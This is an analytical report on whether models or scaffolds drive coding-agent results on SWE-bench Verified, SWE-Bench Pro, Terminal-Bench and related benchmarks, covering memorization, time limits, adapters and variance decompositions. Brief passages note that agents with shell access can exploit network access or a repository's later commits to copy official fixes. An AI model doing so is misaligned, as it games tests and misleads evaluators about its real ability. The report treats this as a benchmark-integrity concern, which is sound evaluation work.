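The second comparison involves a complete change of scaffold, from SWE-agent, which Vals AI used in 2025 with a limit of 150 steps, to mini-SWE-agent. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Benchmark* reports 68.8% for GPT-5 and 58.6% for Grok 4 in the old setup, and 69.0% and 57.8% in the current list. Two models are a small sample, but their results show no sign that the change of scaffold inflated later scores.

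Inconsistent settings therefore make gaps of two or three points hard to interpret, but they are very unlikely to explain the 27-point gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Does this show that the model is what matters?

Every model on the Vals AI list ran in the same scaffold, and their scores were very different, so changing the model alone can raise an agent's resolve rate by tens of points. But the scores don't show how a different scaffold would have changed them. Lewontin made the same point about a population whose members all live in similar conditions. Showing that scaffolds matter less than models would also require experiments that vary the scaffold.

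The size of the model effect also depends on which models are compared. Vals AI lists 84 results for mini-SWE-agent, which span 89 points, from 7.8% for Cohere's Command A to 97.0%. The middle half of the results lie between 69% and about 81%, and the top seven were within two points of each other as of September 2026.

Arguably, the effect is large even without very weak models. GPT-5 led the Vals AI list in August 2025, and a team that kept using it in mini-SWE-agent for another year would have fallen 28 points behind the leader. So the choice of model matters much more to a team deciding whether to upgrade from last year's model than to one choosing among this year's best.

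A more serious problem is that a fixed scaffold can suit some models better than others. For example, mini-SWE-agent probably suits models that are good at using command-line tools. Vals AI describes its setup as a fair comparison because every model gets the same single tool, which puts the burden "squarely on the model rather than the harness". But being limited to that tool may still reduce some models' performance more than others'.

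The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares three sizes of GPT-5.4 in Terminus-2, a scaffold that offers only a command line, and in OpenAI's own Codex. In Terminus-2, the full model scored 50.5%, the mini version 38.3% and the nano version 37.4%. In Codex, they scored 54.7%, 50.7% and 52.1%. The gap between the full and nano versions is about 13 points in Terminus-2 but under three in Codex, so a buyer who saw only the Terminus-2 results would overestimate how much worse the nano version performs in Codex.

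The February 2026 results in Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)* show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranks second of six models in SWE-agent, with 76.0%, but last of the six in mini-SWE-agent, with 68.4%. Of the other five, one gains slightly in mini-SWE-agent and the rest lose at most 4.4 points. Part of Sonnet 4.5's drop may come from settings, since the SWE-bench team got 72.8% with it in mini-SWE-agent at high reasoning effort.

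However, some differences between models appear in every scaffold. In *Beyond Outcomes*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet beats GPT-4o by 8 points in Agentless and by 27 in both SWE-agent and OpenHands. The scaffold changes the size of the lead but not which model is ahead. But DeepSeek V3 leads GPT-4o by 5 points in Agentless and 2 in OpenHands, and trails it by 15 in SWE-agent. A large gap in a single reference scaffold is therefore good evidence that one model is better, but poor evidence of how much better. When the gap is small, or one model seems to have trouble with the scaffold's format, the tester should try a second scaffold before ranking the models.

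### Could the models have memorized the fixes?

Every task in SWE-bench Verified comes from a public issue that predates October 2023, and the developers' fixes are public too. Models trained since then were probably trained on many of these repositories with the fixes included. A model could pass a task by reproducing a memorized fix, and a newer model might have memorized more fixes because its training data contained more copies of them or because it retains more of that data. Memorization could therefore explain part of the rise from 65% to 97%. In 2024, Xia and colleagues listed leaked fixes as a threat to their results.

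Yang and colleagues checked for a related problem and found that SWE-agent's success rate was unrelated to the age of the issue. Models that were recalling fixes might do better on older issues, which have been online longer. But this check is weak when nearly all the issues are older than the model, and it provides little evidence about models trained years later.

The Vals AI results by task length are ambiguous about whether models work the problems out or remember the answers. GPT-5 did far worse on tasks that would take a person hours, as expected if it was working the problems out. GPT-5.6 Sol did equally well on short and long tasks, which could mean that it remembered the answers or that all 500 tasks had become easy for it.

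Newer tasks are a better test, although they are often harder too. According to the benchmark-tracking site Codesota, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored over 70% on Verified but only about 23% on SWE-Bench Pro, which was designed to limit contamination. Pro also requires longer changes, so memorization may not explain the whole drop. In SWE-rebench's December 2025 results, Gemini 3 Flash scored 57.6% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 56.5%. On Verified, Vals AI reports 75.0% and 76.4%. Both models score much lower on the recent tasks but remain about level. If memorization inflated their Verified scores, it seems to have inflated both by a similar amount, which would not distort a comparison between them.

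Large gaps between models also persist on Pro. In the Center for AI Safety's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% in Terminus-2, 19 points more than GPT-5.4 nano in the same scaffold. However, the tasks are public, so models may have memorized some of the fixes. The Center warns that agents with unrestricted shell access can also exploit the network and a repository's version history, though testers can block both more easily than they can remove memorized fixes from a model.

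Even if memorization explained much of the rise, the model would still be the cause of the higher scores, because memorized fixes are part of the model. But switching models would not then bring the same gain on a company's private code, which has no published fixes to memorize. Memorization could also make scaffolds look less useful than they are. Better search tools add little when a model has memorized which line to change, but they might help it a great deal in a codebase that was not in its training data.

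## One model, many scaffolds

The opposite experiment measures a scaffold's contribution by keeping the model fixed and changing the scaffold. In most of the comparisons below, changing the scaffold shifts a model's score by 5 to 15 points, and by much more when the model uses a particular scaffold's tools poorly. But some of the largest published gaps have other causes, such as a badly formatted patch, a short time limit or a change of tester.

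Brand and Denain of the research group Epoch AI wrote in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (June 2025) that a good scaffold can raise performance by "up to 20%" and that scaffolds matter as much as models. They cited three pairs of scores on SWE-bench Verified. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 62.3% to 70.2% with a custom scaffold, and GPT-4o rose from 23% in SWE-agent to 33.2% in Agentless. DeepSeek R1-0528 scored 33% with Epoch AI's own setup, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% in Agentless.

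These gaps are about 8, 10 and 25 points, so "up to 20%" is a loose summary. The largest gap is the hardest to interpret, because a different tester ran each scaffold and some models in Epoch AI's runs often failed to call the tools at all. Brand and Denain also did not compare these gaps with the gaps between models, a comparison they would need to show that scaffolds matter "as much".

### Seven scaffolds on the same 350 tasks

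In *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), Zheng, Han and colleagues ran their own tests of every combination of seven scaffolds and three models. Their 350 tasks are GitHub issues from 43 repositories in eight language groups. Fifty are Python tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and the other 300 come from a multilingual version of SWE-bench. The scaffolds are general-purpose programs rather than dedicated coding tools. OpenClaw, for example, is an assistant that people can reach through messaging apps.

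Every scaffold received the same task prompt, a one-hour limit per task and, where it supported one, a cap of 300 turns. The team blocked internet access except for the connection to the model. It also deleted later commits from each repository, since agents could copy the official fix from them. This lowered Claude Opus 4.7's score in OpenClaw by 8 points on the multilingual tasks. Each scaffold kept its own system prompt, tools, memory and stopping rule, because the team wanted to compare these. The scores below are resolve rates in percent, averaged over three runs.

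| Scaffold | GLM 5.1 | Qwen 3.6-flash | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes Agent | 73.1 | 62.8 | 81.7 |
| OpenClaw | 71.2 | 60.9 | 79.8 |
| ZeroClaw | 69.7 | 58.3 | 76.1 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 69.1 | 56.8 | 76.5 |
| nanobot | 68.7 | 52.5 | 79.6 |
| Meta-Harness | 65.7 | 45.1 | 74.9 |
| GenericAgent | 62.9 | 38.5 | 71.5 |
| Best minus worst | 10.2 | 24.3 | 10.2 |

These differences are large enough to reverse the ranking of two models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash beats GLM 5.1 whenever both use the same scaffold, but GLM 5.1 in Hermes Agent beats DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in GenericAgent. The choice of model still makes a larger difference here. Within any one scaffold, the best and worst models are 18 to 33 points apart. Zheng and colleagues also ran OpenClaw once with each of 11 models, and the scores ranged from 48.6% to 78.0%.

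Much of the gap between scaffolds comes from GenericAgent and Meta-Harness, a modified version of GenericAgent. Without those two, the gaps shrink to 4.4 points for GLM 5.1, 10.3 for Qwen 3.6-flash and 5.6 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. These smaller gaps are more relevant to someone who would never consider GenericAgent, but one reason to consider it is that it was the cheapest scaffold with all three models.

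Meta-Harness also had an unfair advantage because it was developed on the tasks used to test it. Zheng and colleagues started with GenericAgent and had a model read its runs on the 350 test tasks, then rewrite the scaffold to fix what went wrong. After one round of this, the new scaffold scored 3 to 7 points higher than the original, but they warn against reading this as a fair win. The rewrite also helped two models that had no part in producing it, but only on tasks already used to develop it.

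A particular scaffold can lower scores much more with one model than with another. Nanobot scores 10.3 points lower than Hermes Agent with Qwen 3.6-flash, but only 2.1 points lower with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

### How one scaffold scored both 19% and 71%

Zheng and colleagues also report a far larger gap, of 52 points, between two runs of the same scaffold, OpenClaw, with the same model, GLM 5.1. The runs differed in the adapter, the code that passes a benchmark's tasks to a scaffold and collects its patches.

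The grader needs each patch as a "unified diff", a text format that lists the lines to remove and add, along with line numbers and some of the surrounding code so that a program can find where to make the change. The bare adapter put OpenClaw in the task's container, sent it the issue and left the model to write the diff itself. Models are bad at writing diffs, and a wrong line number, a misquoted line or a missing line break at the end can make the whole patch unusable. The grader could not apply the patch on 69.1% of the tasks, so those tasks counted as failures even if the idea behind the fix was right. The resolve rate was 19.3%.

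With the full adapter, the model edited the files using OpenClaw's tools, and the adapter then used Git, the version-control program, to generate a diff. Fewer than 1.5% of patches failed to apply, and the resolve rate was 71.2%.

The format problem seems to account for most of the difference. The bare adapter produced a usable patch on 30.9% of tasks and resolved 19.3% of all tasks, so about 62% of its usable patches were correct. If all its patches had been usable and equally likely to be correct, it would have scored about 62% overall, so the format would explain about 43 of the 52 points. It could explain somewhat less, because short and easy fixes are probably the easiest to write as a valid diff.

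For someone choosing a scaffold, this isn't a scaffold effect. Both runs used OpenClaw, and people who use OpenClaw on their own code can let it edit the files. The 19.3% is the result of a poor connection between OpenClaw and the benchmark. The way a model hands over its changes is arguably part of its interface, and the SWE-agent paper showed that interfaces matter. A product that made models write their own diffs would have this problem, as the earliest systems tested on SWE-bench did. So the experiment is good evidence that a bad output format can ruin an agent, but it provides little evidence of how much the scaffolds in actual use differ.

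It is also a reason to doubt other gaps, because testers have to connect each scaffold to the benchmark and may do it better for some than for others. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a milder case on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Some of the benchmark's containers lacked a standard package, which made Claude Code crash. The AI company Z.ai fixed this and other container problems, and reported that Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 52.4% to 57.9%. Anyone who had compared Claude Code with another scaffold before the repair could have blamed the lost points on Claude Code's design.

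### Ten models on a wider range of work

*Harness-Bench* covers more models than *Claw-SWE-Bench* but runs each combination only once. Of its 274 general tasks, only 81 are software-engineering tasks, and many of the others involve business operations, research or running computer systems. The benchmark also gives partial credit, so its main score is not a resolve rate.

For nine of the ten models, the best and worst scaffolds are 5.0 to 9.5 points apart. As in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, one weak scaffold often accounts for much of the gap. Nanobot comes last with six of the ten models, and without it the gap for GPT-5.6 Sol falls from 6.6 points to 3.3.

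The tenth model, Qwen3.8-27B, scores 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose, a gap of 39.2 points. This is partly because Qwen kept calling a file-reading tool that Goose does not have, while other models read text files through Goose's command line. But calls to missing tools appeared on only 33 of the 261 tasks inspected, so they cannot explain the whole gap. In some runs Qwen got past the error, worked out what to do and then never wrote the required files. A buyer should avoid this combination, but this result does not show that scaffolds typically make a 39-point difference.

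Partial credit can also hide differences that would matter in coding. GLM-5.3 has similar average scores in Codex (68.6) and OpenCode (70.3), but it completes every part of the task 22.3% of the time in Codex and 35.8% of the time in OpenCode. This 13.5-point gap is probably closer to the difference a resolve rate would show than the 1.7-point gap in average scores.

Choosing a scaffold helps less when the choice has to work on new tasks. On those tasks, giving each model its own scaffold instead of using one for all models raised the rate of fully completed tasks by 2.5 to 2.7 points and barely changed the average score. This comparison used the best shared scaffold, so a team using a poor one could gain more.

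### Terminal-Bench and the effect of time limits

Some of the widest gaps between scaffolds come from Terminal-Bench 2.0. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* analyzes its public leaderboard, where GPT-5 scored 33.9% in mini-SWE-agent, 35.2% in Terminus 2 and 49.6% in Codex CLI. *CLI-Gym* (2026) lists a leaderboard score of 43.8% in OpenHands. Across the 20 models with results in at least three scaffolds, the median gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 13.6 points, and 14 of the models had a gap of at least 10 points.

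The survey calls this evidence observational because the teams that submitted results may have used different prompts, software versions and budgets. Some may also have tuned their scaffolds to the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6's scores range from 58.0% in Claude Code to 76.4% in Meta-Harness, but according to Zheng and colleagues, the original Meta-Harness experiment on Terminal-Bench used the same tasks for tuning and for the final score. Without Meta-Harness, the gap would still be 16.7 points, because the next-best scaffold listed for that model, Terminus-KIRA, reached 74.7%.

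Time limits are a more serious complication. Buchanan and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in Codex and in Terminus 2 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a repaired version of the benchmark. Codex led by about 20 points under the standard time limits, but most of that lead disappeared when the researchers allowed up to 32 times as long. For GPT-5.4 mini, the lead fell from 30 points to 5. They conclude that Codex mostly made the models faster rather than more capable.

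Speed helps anyone who has to wait for the result, but a team that can leave an agent running overnight would gain much less from switching to Codex than the standard scores suggest. GPT-5's 16-point gap may also shrink when agents have more time, since the leaderboard's rules forbid changing the time limits. This is a guess, because Buchanan and colleagues tested neither GPT-5 nor mini-SWE-agent.

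Evidence also suggests that gaps between scaffolds on Terminal-Bench do not carry over to repairing repositories. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) compares mini-SWE-agent with an experimental scaffold called SPELL, using GPT-5.4 with the same reasoning effort, budget and time limit in both. On 80 tasks from Terminal-Bench, mini-SWE-agent solved 44 and SPELL solved 36. On the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, mini-SWE-agent solved 168, SPELL 171 and Codex CLI 172. A developer who mainly wants bugs fixed would have little reason to choose among the three based on these resolve rates.

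### Claude Opus 4.5 and the problem of vendor tests

Companies that sell coding agents also publish comparisons with the model held fixed. Future AGI's *Coding Agent Harness Benchmarks*, an article from a company that sells evaluation software, collects four results for Claude Opus 4.5 on the 731 public tasks of the original SWE-Bench Pro:

| Scaffold | Resolve rate | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|
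| SWE-agent | 45.89% | Scale AI, which built the benchmark |
| Claude Code | 49.75% | Augment Code, a vendor |
| Cursor | 50.21% | Augment Code |
| Auggie | 51.80% | Augment Code, which makes Auggie |

The six-point difference between the first and last rows may not be due to the scaffold alone, because the rows also have different testers. Even with the same scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, two testers' scores for the same models differed by about two points on average. Augment Code's February 2026 post also does not state its budget or how many attempts each agent had.

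The three results from Augment Code are easier to compare because they share a setup. The highest and lowest scores differ by only 2.05 points, or 15 tasks. Augment Code's own product, Auggie, came first, and the company presumably knew best how to configure it. The runs also included the faulty tasks that SWE-Bench Pro V2 later repaired or removed. The results are therefore weak evidence that Auggie is better than Claude Code, and somewhat better evidence that the three commercial scaffolds performed about equally well with this model.

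Results on SWE-bench Verified are similarly close. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent and 77.6% in the far more elaborate OpenHands. Anthropic's own scaffold reached 80.9%. The survey attributes such leads to the developers' scaffolds but also warns that reasoning settings and retry budgets differ between sources, and either could account for a few points.

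Scaffold changes can have much larger effects when the model has little room for its history. Future AGI describes an August 2026 experiment, *Same Model, Different Harness*, that kept the model and tasks fixed and gave the model a small context window. The modified scaffold shortened old tool output as the window filled and intervened when the agent repeated itself or stalled. On 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the number of complete solutions rose from 43 to 72, a gain of 17 percentage points. The same changes also helped three other models without further tuning. This is among the clearest evidence that a scaffold can greatly improve an agent, although a model with a larger context window might gain less.

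### Can five scaffolds solve more than one?

All these comparisons use overall scores, but two scaffolds with the same score may solve different tasks. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCreate*, use this to argue that hand-built scaffolds waste much of a model's ability. They compared five leading open-source agents on SWE-bench Lite, all using GPT-4o. The best agent solved 147 of the 300 tasks, but at least one of the five solved 184. They conclude that GPT-4o could solve the additional 37, and that the best agent missed them because of its scaffold.

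The first half of that conclusion is reasonable, since GPT-4o did produce a working fix for each of those tasks. The second half does not follow, because agents behave differently from run to run. Running the best agent five times would also have solved more than 147 different tasks, but the comparison includes no such reruns.

Five runs of the best agent alone could solve as many different tasks as the five scaffolds solved together. Suppose the agent always solves 108 of the tasks, has an even chance on another 78 and never solves the rest. It would solve 147 on average. Any two runs would differ on about 39 tasks, or 13%, which is the median that Liu and Han measured for reruns on a harder set of tasks. Only about one in 32 of the uncertain tasks would remain unsolved after five runs, so the agent would solve about 184 different tasks in total.

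The exact match is a coincidence, and the result depends on the assumptions. If two runs disagreed on 13% of tasks but the agent had an 80% chance of solving each uncertain task, five runs would together solve about 171 tasks; with a 20% chance, they would solve about 205. The flip rate for these GPT-4o agents could also have been quite different from 13%. But chance could plausibly explain much of the gap of 37, and perhaps all of it.

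Hao and colleagues also note that only 52 tasks were solved by all five agents, which they take as a sign that scaffolds lead the model to different solutions. This is not decisive either, because chance variation between runs could also reduce the overlap. The weakest agent solved only 102 tasks. If it had an even chance of solving each of 78 tasks, like the best agent in the example, five runs of it would have only about 65 solved tasks in common.

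A better test would compare one run of each of the five scaffolds with five runs of the best one. If the five scaffolds together still solved more tasks, that would be good evidence that different scaffolds suit different problems.

Other pairs of scaffolds show the same pattern and the same ambiguity. On SWE-bench Lite, mini-SWE-agent and SPELL solved 155 tasks in common, while mini-SWE-agent alone solved another 13 and SPELL alone another 16. Their scores were statistically indistinguishable, but together they solved 184 tasks. In *Harness-Bench*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro fully completed 25 tasks only in Codex and 31 only in OpenCode. The scaffold that succeeded with DeepSeek also had the higher average score across the other nine models on only 21 of these 56 tasks, fewer than expected by chance. *Harness-Bench* infers that each scaffold's advantages depend on the model, but with one run per combination,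 they could also be luck.

Even a real advantage of this kind would be hard to use, because a team would need to know in advance which scaffold suits which task, or run several and recognize the correct patch. Hao and colleagues instead propose having a model study an agent's past runs and write a better scaffold. They tested this with GPT-5-mini on tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Their scaffold solved 127 of 211 Django tasks and 35 of 55 SymPy tasks, while the best of eight alternatives solved 125 and 34.

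## How much of the variation belongs to models and how much to scaffolds

Measuring how much models and scaffolds each contribute requires results for many models in many scaffolds. Public leaderboards contain hundreds of such results, and most analyses of them attribute more of the variation to models. Where enough models and scaffolds appear in multiple combinations to separate their effects, the best estimates attribute roughly 80 to 90% of the variation to the model. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified is much less certain than the one for Terminal-Bench 2.0 because few of its models appear in more than one scaffold.

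### Splitting an agent's ability into parts

Bulut published the most complete attempt in November 2026, using a method from the statistics of exams. Each agent is a test taker and each task is a question. The chance p that an agent solves a task follows this formula:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = μ(m) + γ(s) + δ(m, s) − b(j)

The left side is the log-odds of success, measured in logits. It is 0 when the chance is 50%, 1 when it is 73% and 2 when it is 88%. The right side has four terms:

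- μ(m) is the model effect, the amount that model m adds to the log-odds in every scaffold.
- γ(s) is the scaffold effect, the amount that scaffold s adds for every model.
- δ(m, s) is the pair effect, which covers whatever the first two terms leave unexplained about a combination.
- b(j) is the difficulty of task j.

The first three terms add up to the agent's ability. In an invented example, a model effect of 1.0, a scaffold effect of 0.5 and a pair effect of −0.2 give an ability of 1.3. On a task with a difficulty of 0.3, the log-odds are 1.0, so the agent has a 73% chance of solving it. On a task with a difficulty of 2.3, the log-odds are −1.0 and the chance is 27%.

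Log-odds account for the ceiling on scores. A scaffold effect of 0.5 on the log-odds scale raises a 50% chance of success to 62%, but a 95% chance only to 97%. A scaffold can therefore have the same effect on two models in log-odds and still add fewer percentage points to the better one.

Bulut assumes that model effects follow a bell curve and estimates their variance, then does the same for scaffold effects and pair effects. Each factor's share is its variance divided by the sum of the three. That sum excludes task difficulty, so a model share of 53% means that models account for 53% of the variance in ability between agents, not 53% of the variance in passes and failures.

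The pair effect includes more than the interaction between model and scaffold. Bulut's fit gives every submitted run its own value, so the effect also includes anything else that differs between two runs with the same labels, such as a new version of the scaffold or more attempts.

### The shares on two leaderboards

Bulut applied the formula to 166 runs that teams submitted to SWE-bench Verified between October 2023 and September 2026, and to 143 runs on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

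| Runs analyzed | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 runs | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 109 runs that name a single model | 68% | 24% | 7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 35 runs where models and scaffolds overlap | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 runs | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, 98 runs where models and scaffolds overlap | 91% | 5% | 4% |

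The first row is unreliable because models and scaffolds are confounded. Of the 111 models, 93 appear in only one scaffold, and 39 of the 65 scaffolds ran with only one model. When a model and a scaffold appear only with each other, their results can't separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. The fit then divides the credit in proportion to the estimated variances. An agent like this with an ability of 2.0 would have about 1.1 credited to its model, 0.8 to its scaffold and 0.2 to the pair, even if its ability came entirely from the scaffold. Bulut considers the 38% hard to trust for this reason.

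To get the 35 overlapping runs, Bulut repeatedly removed any run whose model appeared in only one scaffold or whose scaffold appeared with only one model. Ten models and ten scaffolds remained, but the runs cover at most 35 of the 100 possible combinations. The 95% intervals are therefore wide, at 54 to 93% for the model, 2 to 39% for the scaffold and 2 to 14% for the pair. A test of whether the formula should include a scaffold effect was inconclusive in this group (p = 0.11), although Bulut notes that the test is conservative.

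The 53% and 81% figures describe different groups of models, so the second is not a correction of the first. The estimated model variance is about three times as large in the overlapping group (5.11) as across all runs (1.66). The scaffold variance changes much less, from 1.19 across all runs to 0.85 in the overlapping group. If the models in the overlapping group had varied only as much as models do across all runs, the shares would have been about 59% for the model, 30% for the scaffold and 11% for the model-scaffold pair. The model's share is therefore higher in that group mainly because its ten models differ so much from each other.

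The Terminal-Bench result is firmer because more than half of its 55 models appear in several scaffolds and most runs attempted each task five times. The intervals for the share of variation are 82 to 93% for the model, 4 to 14% for the scaffold and 2 to 6% for the model-scaffold pair. Bulut also estimated model effects without using Terminus 2, the benchmark's reference scaffold, and they had a correlation of 0.95 with the same models' abilities in Terminus 2. This is good evidence that the formula can recover how models compare even from a leaderboard where teams chose their own scaffolds.

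Differences between scaffolds can still be useful even though they account for 8% of the variation. That share corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.47 logits, so a scaffold one standard deviation above average raises a 50% chance of solving a task to 62%. A model one standard deviation above average raises the same 50% chance to 82%. On the same leaderboard, the median gap between a model's best and worst scaffolds was 13.6 points.

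### Do the effects simply add up?

Bulut's formula extends one from *Agent Psychometrics* (2026), in which Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues defined an agent's ability as the model's ability plus the scaffold's, with no extra effect for particular pairings. They wanted to combine leaderboards that share few agents and to predict how untested pairings would perform. If the two effects just add together, a good scaffold helps every model by the same number of logits, and one ranking of scaffolds would apply to all models.

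Ge and colleagues tested their additive formula by hiding some agents' results on SWE-bench Verified and predicting them from other runs that used the same models and scaffolds. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success had received a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure; guessing scores 0.5. The formula scored 0.930, while a baseline that used only how often other agents solved each task scored 0.852. An ordinary exam model fitted to all the data, including the hidden results, scored 0.949. Ge and colleagues conclude that ability divides into independent model and scaffold parts, but they warn that this may stop being true as developers train more models alongside specialized scaffolds.

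However, good predictions of this kind are weak evidence that the effects add. Ge and colleagues also tried seven other ways of combining the two abilities. Adding them scored 0.939 in this test, while counting only the better ability scored 0.937, and so did counting only the worse. AUC therefore barely distinguishes between very different accounts of how a model and a scaffold work together. Bulut's analysis suggests this is because most of the accuracy in predicting individual results comes from knowing which tasks are hard.

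Bulut tested additivity more directly by fitting the formula with and without the pair effect. The standard measure of the difference in fit, twice the difference in log-likelihood, was 228 across all the SWE-bench Verified runs and 181 for the overlapping runs on Terminal-Bench 2.0. If there were no pair effects, it would exceed 3.84 less than 5% of the time, so ability is not strictly additive on either benchmark. But the departure is fairly small. On SWE-bench Verified, pair effects have a standard deviation of 0.54 logits, compared with 1.29 for model effects.

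An additive formula may still be good enough for a team that wants to know how an untried combination will perform. Bulut hid runs and predicted their resolve rates from the model and scaffold effects:

| Average error in predicted resolve rate | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Bulut's formula | 7.4 points | 4.1 points |
| Average of the same model's other runs | 7.2 points | 4.9 points |
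| Average of all other runs | 19.3 points | 18.4 points |

The SWE-bench Verified column covers 36 runs whose model and scaffold had each appeared elsewhere but never together. The other column covers 102 runs whose model and scaffold both appeared in other runs. When only the model or only the scaffold had appeared before, the error rose to about 11 points on both benchmarks.

Knowing the scaffold helped prediction surprisingly little. On SWE-bench Verified, predictions from the model's average alone would have been slightly more accurate. But an error of 7 points is as large as many of the gaps between scaffolds that a team would care about, so these predictions can't replace a trial.

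### Does a scaffold's ranking depend on the model?

Liu and colleagues tested individual cases for interactions, in which the gap between two scaffolds changes with the model. Each case compared two scaffolds that had both run with the same two models. For example, an agent from the software company EPAM beat SWE-agent by 95 tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but by only 51 with Claude 4 Sonnet, an interaction of 44 tasks, or 8.8 percentage points. To judge whether such a difference could depend on the particular tasks in the benchmark, they recalculated it on 100,000 random resamples of the 500 tasks. Six of nine interactions remained significant after a correction for running nine tests. Without a case involving a retrieval system from 2023, five of eight were significant.

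In some cases, the scaffold that did better with one model did worse with another. According to Bulut's figures, the EPAM agent resolved 53% of tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that model's best result in the overlapping group. With GPT-4o it resolved only 26%, while the Agentless and AutoCodeRover scaffolds resolved 38 to 39%.

These interactions may depend partly on which version of a scaffold is used. EPAM submitted three runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resolved 198, 277 and 314 tasks, and Liu and colleagues used the average, 263. If they had used the lowest, EPAM's lead over SWE-agent would have been 30 tasks, smaller than its lead with Claude 4 Sonnet, and the interaction would have changed sign. The reversal against Agentless would also have disappeared. Agentless resolved 50.8% of tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 39.6% in EPAM's lowest run, so Agentless would have led EPAM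 with both models.

Resampling the tasks does not account for this, because it treats each submitted run as fixed. Liu and colleagues checked the best submission for each combination, and five of nine interactions remained significant after correction. Averaging different versions is therefore unlikely to explain everything, but three quite different scores under one scaffold name are a poor basis for deciding which models that scaffold suits.

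### Why Liu and colleagues found a closer contest

Liu and colleagues fitted ranges of 47.9 points for models and 37.6 for scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, and so described the two contributions as comparable. This seems hard to reconcile with Bulut's shares of 81% for models and 14% for scaffolds on the same benchmark. Neither paper explains the difference, so the explanation that follows is partly inference.

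Part of the apparent disagreement between the two analyses is arithmetic. The range for models is about 1.3 times the range for scaffolds, but variance shares are based on squares, and the ratio becomes 1.6 when squared. The fit also covers ten scaffolds but only seven models, which tends to widen the range for scaffolds. If both sets of effects followed bell curves, the ranges would imply standard deviations of about 17.7 points for models and 12.2 for scaffolds, or variance shares of about 68% and 32%. Both shares are inside Bulut's intervals for the overlapping runs, so the two analyses may not disagree.

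The measurement scale could explain some of the remaining gap. Liu and colleagues used percentage points, while Bulut used log-odds, which stretch differences near 0% and 100%. In log-odds, the distance from 2% to 10% is about five times the distance from 50% to 58%. Bulut's scale would therefore put the weakest early models very far from the rest, which would raise the share of variation attributed to models. It would do the same to a very weak scaffold, so the net effect depends on which runs are in the sample.

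The samples differ. Liu and colleagues used 134 submissions that were public in July 2026 and found a single usable model name for only 61 of them. Their fit uses 20 combinations, at least one of which comes from the 2023 retrieval system. Retrieval systems had no agent loop and resolved only a few percent of SWE-bench tasks, so this one probably sets the bottom of the scaffold range. If so, much of the 37.6-point range reflects the benefit of having an agent loop at all, which doesn't help anyone choose between Claude Code and OpenCode, since both have one. Liu and colleagues repeated the interaction tests without the retrieval system but did not report new ranges.

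The fitted formula also has no interaction term, so any effect specific to a model-scaffold pair is counted as part of the model's effect or the scaffold's. When Bulut left the interaction term out of the analysis of the overlapping runs, the scaffold's share of the variation rose from 14% to 19%.

Finally, a formula with seven models and ten scaffolds has 16 numbers to adjust, so 20 combinations leave little data to check it against. Liu and colleagues report that it accounts for 98.9% of the variance in scores, but it would account for about 79% on average even if the scores were random. The fitted ranges are therefore rough estimates, and the close fit is only weak evidence that the model and scaffold effects add.

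### Three models in the same three scaffolds

Teams put extra work into tuning a scaffold for a particular model, and no formula can correct a leaderboard for that work. Bulut, like Liu and colleagues, therefore warns against treating the estimates as causal.

Dan and colleagues avoided this problem by running every combination of three open-weight models and three scaffolds (Pi, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent) on the 642 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro V2. Each agent had 50 minutes per task. Pi and OpenCode have tools for reading, searching and editing files. Mini-SWE-agent limited each command to 30 seconds, and the other two had no such limit.

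| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

The model accounts for 2.65% of the variance in whether an attempt passed, the scaffold for 0.29%, and the interaction between them for 0.36%. Of the 3.30% that these explain together, about 80% comes from the model, 9% from the scaffold and 11% from the interaction, which is close to Bulut's result for the overlapping runs on SWE-bench Verified.

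Even a large difference between agents looks small as a share of the variance in single passes and failures. For example, if two agents resolve 90% and 97% of tasks, the gap between them accounts for only about 2% of the variance in their individual results. The shares of the smaller total are therefore more useful for comparing models with scaffolds.

Even these shares depend heavily on Inkling. If we remove it and recalculate from the six remaining scores, the model accounts for about a third of the variation, the scaffold for a sixth and the interaction for half. Removing it also reduces the total variation, measured by the sum of squares, by 98%. Each score has a standard error of 0.6 to 1.4 points, so much of the remaining variation could be chance.

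In comparisons on the same tasks, only one of the six differences between scaffolds for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 was significant, a 1.7-point advantage for OpenCode over Pi with Kimi K3 (p = 0.03). One such result among six tests is weak evidence. Both models scored within five points of the maximum in every scaffold, so the benchmark could not have shown a large benefit from a better scaffold. Inkling scored 5.8 points lower in Pi than in mini-SWE-agent and 7.5 points lower than in OpenCode, and both differences were significant (p < 0.001). The scaffold therefore matters to Inkling users mainly because Pi is a bad choice.

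### Comparing the ranges side by side

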